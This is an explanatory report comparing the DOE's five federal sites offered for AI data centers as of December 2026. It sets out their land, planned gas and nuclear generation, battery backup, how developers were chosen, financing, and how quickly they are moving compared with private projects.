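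The National Nuclear Security Administration stressed that choosing Amentum for negotiations was not a final lease award. The project also needed permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals. In December, *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer 2026, Atlanta Journal-Constitution) still described the site as a "future home for data centers".

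Savannah River has a weaker grid connection than the old enrichment plants. Perkins Coie listed four 115-kilovolt lines there, while Portsmouth's older lines run at three times that voltage. The firm also listed a 20 MW biomass plant and two 75 MW solar farms in development at Savannah River. Together, the three generators would produce at most 170 MW, about a sixth of what the data center needs. Amentum therefore depends more than SB Energy does on new generation to open its first buildings.

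### Oak Ridge and Idaho

DOE used Oak Ridge's national laboratory to promote the site. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, called the offer "more than a ground lease" because a company could also work with the laboratory's researchers, according to the department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). Companies submitted proposals, but in August 2026 DOE spokesman Ben Williams told Hellbender Press, an environmental journal in Tennessee, that the department was turning them down for now to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah.

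Williams gave no other reason and did not rule out future data centers at Oak Ridge. DOE may have lacked the staff to negotiate so many leases at once. Its cleanup office handles Portsmouth, Paducah and the larger of the two areas at Oak Ridge. The NNSA runs the Savannah River project separately, which could explain why that one went ahead.

The Oak Ridge land also had drawbacks, including the protected footprint of the wartime enrichment plant. DOE had opened a visitor platform overlooking the footprint five weeks before inviting proposals. Data centers are also controversial in the area. The two surrounding counties have moved to ban new ones for two years, although the bans do not apply within the city of Oak Ridge.

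Oak Ridge has uses for its land besides data centers. The Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State Launches Nation’s Next American Energy* (2026) reports that DOE has transferred more than 2,500 acres to the local community and that businesses there have announced about $10 billion of investment. The projects include a uranium enrichment plant, a factory for very small reactors and a plant to recycle nuclear fuel. Oak Ridge therefore gives up less by turning down data centers than a site with few other prospects would.

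DOE offered 44,000 acres in Idaho, by far the most of any site and nearly 12 times the size of the whole Portsmouth reservation. It gave priority to projects with new kinds of power or storage, including advanced reactors, geothermal plants and systems that store cold underground, according to DOE's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. Part of the land had already been studied in detail for a group of small reactors, a project that NuScale cancelled in 2023.

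DOE expected to announce its Idaho selection on 19 December 2025, according to Holland & Knight. Almost a year later, it does not appear to have named a developer. It may be negotiating privately or may have received no proposal it liked. Plentiful federal land and existing reactor studies were not enough to produce a quick deal there.

### The five sites side by side

| Site | Land | Planned data centers | Planned power | How DOE chose | Developer | Tenant | Status in early December 2026 |
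| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portsmouth | 189 federal acres, plus private land | 10 GW | About 10 GW, including 9.2 GW of gas | No known public competition | SB Energy | OpenAI | Lease signed; limited grading under way on private land |
| Paducah | About 785 acres offered | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Public request for offers | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | None announced | Developers selected; DOE still working on the lease in August |
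| Savannah River | 250 to 450 acres expected | 1 GW | About 2 GW, first gas and later nuclear | Public request for proposals | Amentum | None announced | Developer selected to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge | About 245 acres offered | None selected | Nuclear and geothermal preferred | Public request for proposals | None | None | Proposals turned down for now |
| Idaho | 44,000 acres offered | None selected | Nuclear and geothermal preferred | Public request for applications | None announced | None announced | No selection announced |

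DOE wrote in July 2025 that it was evaluating more sites for later competitions. Of the 12 sites DOE had left out, Portsmouth appears to be the only one where it has since announced a data center project. Portsmouth accounts for 10 GW of the 12.8 GW now planned across the program, or 78%.

The amount of land DOE offered had little to do with the size of the project that followed. Idaho has no announced project, while the largest campus began with the smallest area in the table. SB Energy could plan a campus that large only because it also had private land next door.

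The plans for the other sites give a second way to estimate how much of the Portsmouth campus could fit on its 189 federal acres. The Savannah River plan puts 1 GW on 250 to 450 acres, or 2.2 to 4 MW an acre, and the Paducah plan puts 1.8 GW on 785 acres, or about 2.3 MW an acre. At those densities, 189 acres would hold 0.4 to 0.8 GW, enough for about one of the 17 planned buildings. That is the low end of the range in SB Energy's permit filings, which allowed for one to three buildings on the federal land. The estimate is rough because developers may not use all the land that DOE offers.

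### Gas first, nuclear later

DOE asked for nuclear and geothermal power, but the companies it chose are starting with gas. In December 2025, Akers described a three-phase plan for Paducah that would include advanced nuclear power. DOE's announcement seven months later covered only gas plants and batteries. The plan for Savannah River still includes nuclear power, but only as a later replacement for gas.

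Perkins Coie had already noted that new reactors take far longer to build than data centers. A company that wants to open its first buildings in 2028 can't wait for a reactor that might be finished in the 2030s. SB Energy's choice of gas at Portsmouth is therefore typical of the programme, although DOE never held a competition there in which it could have asked for another power source.

The three projects differ more in how their generation would compare with demand. Portsmouth's gas plants would fall 0.8 GW short of what a fully loaded campus needs, even with every unit running. Paducah's would produce 0.2 GW more than its campus needs. Savannah River's planned 2 GW of generation is about twice the size of its data center, although the NNSA did not say whether all of it would be available during the gas phase.

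DOE wrote that Paducah's generation and storage would exceed the campus's needs, with the excess going to the regional grid. The 2 GW of gas plants would exceed those needs by only 0.2 GW. The 2.6 GW of batteries wouldn't add to the continuous supply, because batteries only store electricity that power plants have already produced.

The batteries would be more useful in a breakdown. Suppose Paducah had a generating unit of 725 MW, the size that another developer plans to use in Ohio, and it stopped while the campus was fully loaded. The remaining gas units would be about 0.5 GW short. DOE did not say how long the batteries could run. If they could run for four hours at full power, as DOE assumed for new batteries in its national forecast, they would hold:

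2.6 GW × 4 hours = 10.4 gigawatt-hours

That could cover the 0.5 GW gap for about 20 hours, so Paducah might need no power from its neighbors' plants during a short breakdown. Portsmouth would need about 1.5 GW from the grid in the same situation, unless SB Energy added batteries too.

### Competition, direct deals and foreign money

Negotiating directly with a developer was quicker than holding a competition. DOE took about nine months at Paducah and almost ten at Savannah River to go from inviting proposals to choosing a developer, with a lease still to negotiate. At Portsmouth, about three months passed between DOE's proposal to lease the land and the reported signing. Private talks must have started earlier, but nobody has said when. If New Day Data Centers, which registered in Ohio in August 2025, was acting for SB Energy, the talks lasted at least six months. Six months would still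 be shorter than either competition.

The slower process at Paducah and Savannah River let DOE compare rival offers, but the public has not yet seen much benefit. DOE announced both selections without giving the rent or length of the lease, as it had at Portsmouth. It also did not say how many companies had applied or why it preferred the winners. The NNSA promised to release more about the Savannah River lease, so those terms may become public later.

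Portsmouth is the only site that depends on money from a foreign government, which comes through the trade agreement with Japan. Its developer is also Japanese-owned. DOE described the Paducah investment as entirely private. Brookfield Asset Management is based in New York, according to ABC News, but its parent company is Canadian. NextEra and Amentum are American.

Access to financing and customers may matter more for the size of the projects than whether DOE used a competition or a direct deal. Developers at Paducah and Savannah River have to raise money for their power plants from investors who want to see customers first, and neither project has announced one. At Portsmouth, SB Energy already had Japanese financing for its gas plants before OpenAI signed, and OpenAI was already a shareholder.

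### Have federal sites moved faster than private ones?

DOE's program had not produced a working data center by early December 2026. OpenAI's Stargate data center, on private land in Texas, opened in 2025, according to Van Brimmer. DOE published its list of sites that same year.

The Texas project had a head start because construction began in 2024, before Biden or Trump had offered any DOE land. It is also much smaller than the Portsmouth campus, so it is fairer to compare how long each takes to build its first phase. Texas took a little over a year. SB Energy would take one to two years at Portsmouth if it started at the end of 2026 and opened its first 800 MW during 2028, so federal land would not make that stage any quicker.

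SB Energy's other projects also offer little evidence that building on federal land is an advantage. The company was already building two smaller data centers in Texas while Piketon was still under development. This shows that SB Energy could start building elsewhere without DOE's help, though it does not prove that private land is faster.

Developers have found plenty of sites near Savannah River outside the federal reservation. Van Brimmer counted 12 data center projects along the river in Georgia and South Carolina, including a Google campus outside Augusta and an OpenAI campus near Savannah. Only one of the 12 is DOE's. Together, the projects would need about 6.3 GW, less than two-thirds of what SB Energy plans at Portsmouth.

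These projects can still face a long wait for power. The OpenAI campus near Savannah would be eight miles from Plant McIntosh, a gas-fired power station that Georgia Power is expanding. The utility expects the first new turbine there between 2029 and 2031. SB Energy hopes to open the first part of its Ohio gas plant in the third quarter of 2028. If it succeeds, Portsmouth will have new generation sooner than Plant McIntosh. That would be mainly because SB Energy reserved turbines early, which it could also have done for a private site.

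The Ohio Power Siting Board has approved the off-grid gas plant for the Fairfield County data center, which is not on federal land. SB Energy's first gas plant, which is about a third larger, is still waiting for its public hearing before the same board. The comparison is imperfect because the two developers may have applied at different times and SB Energy's plant also needs a grid connection.
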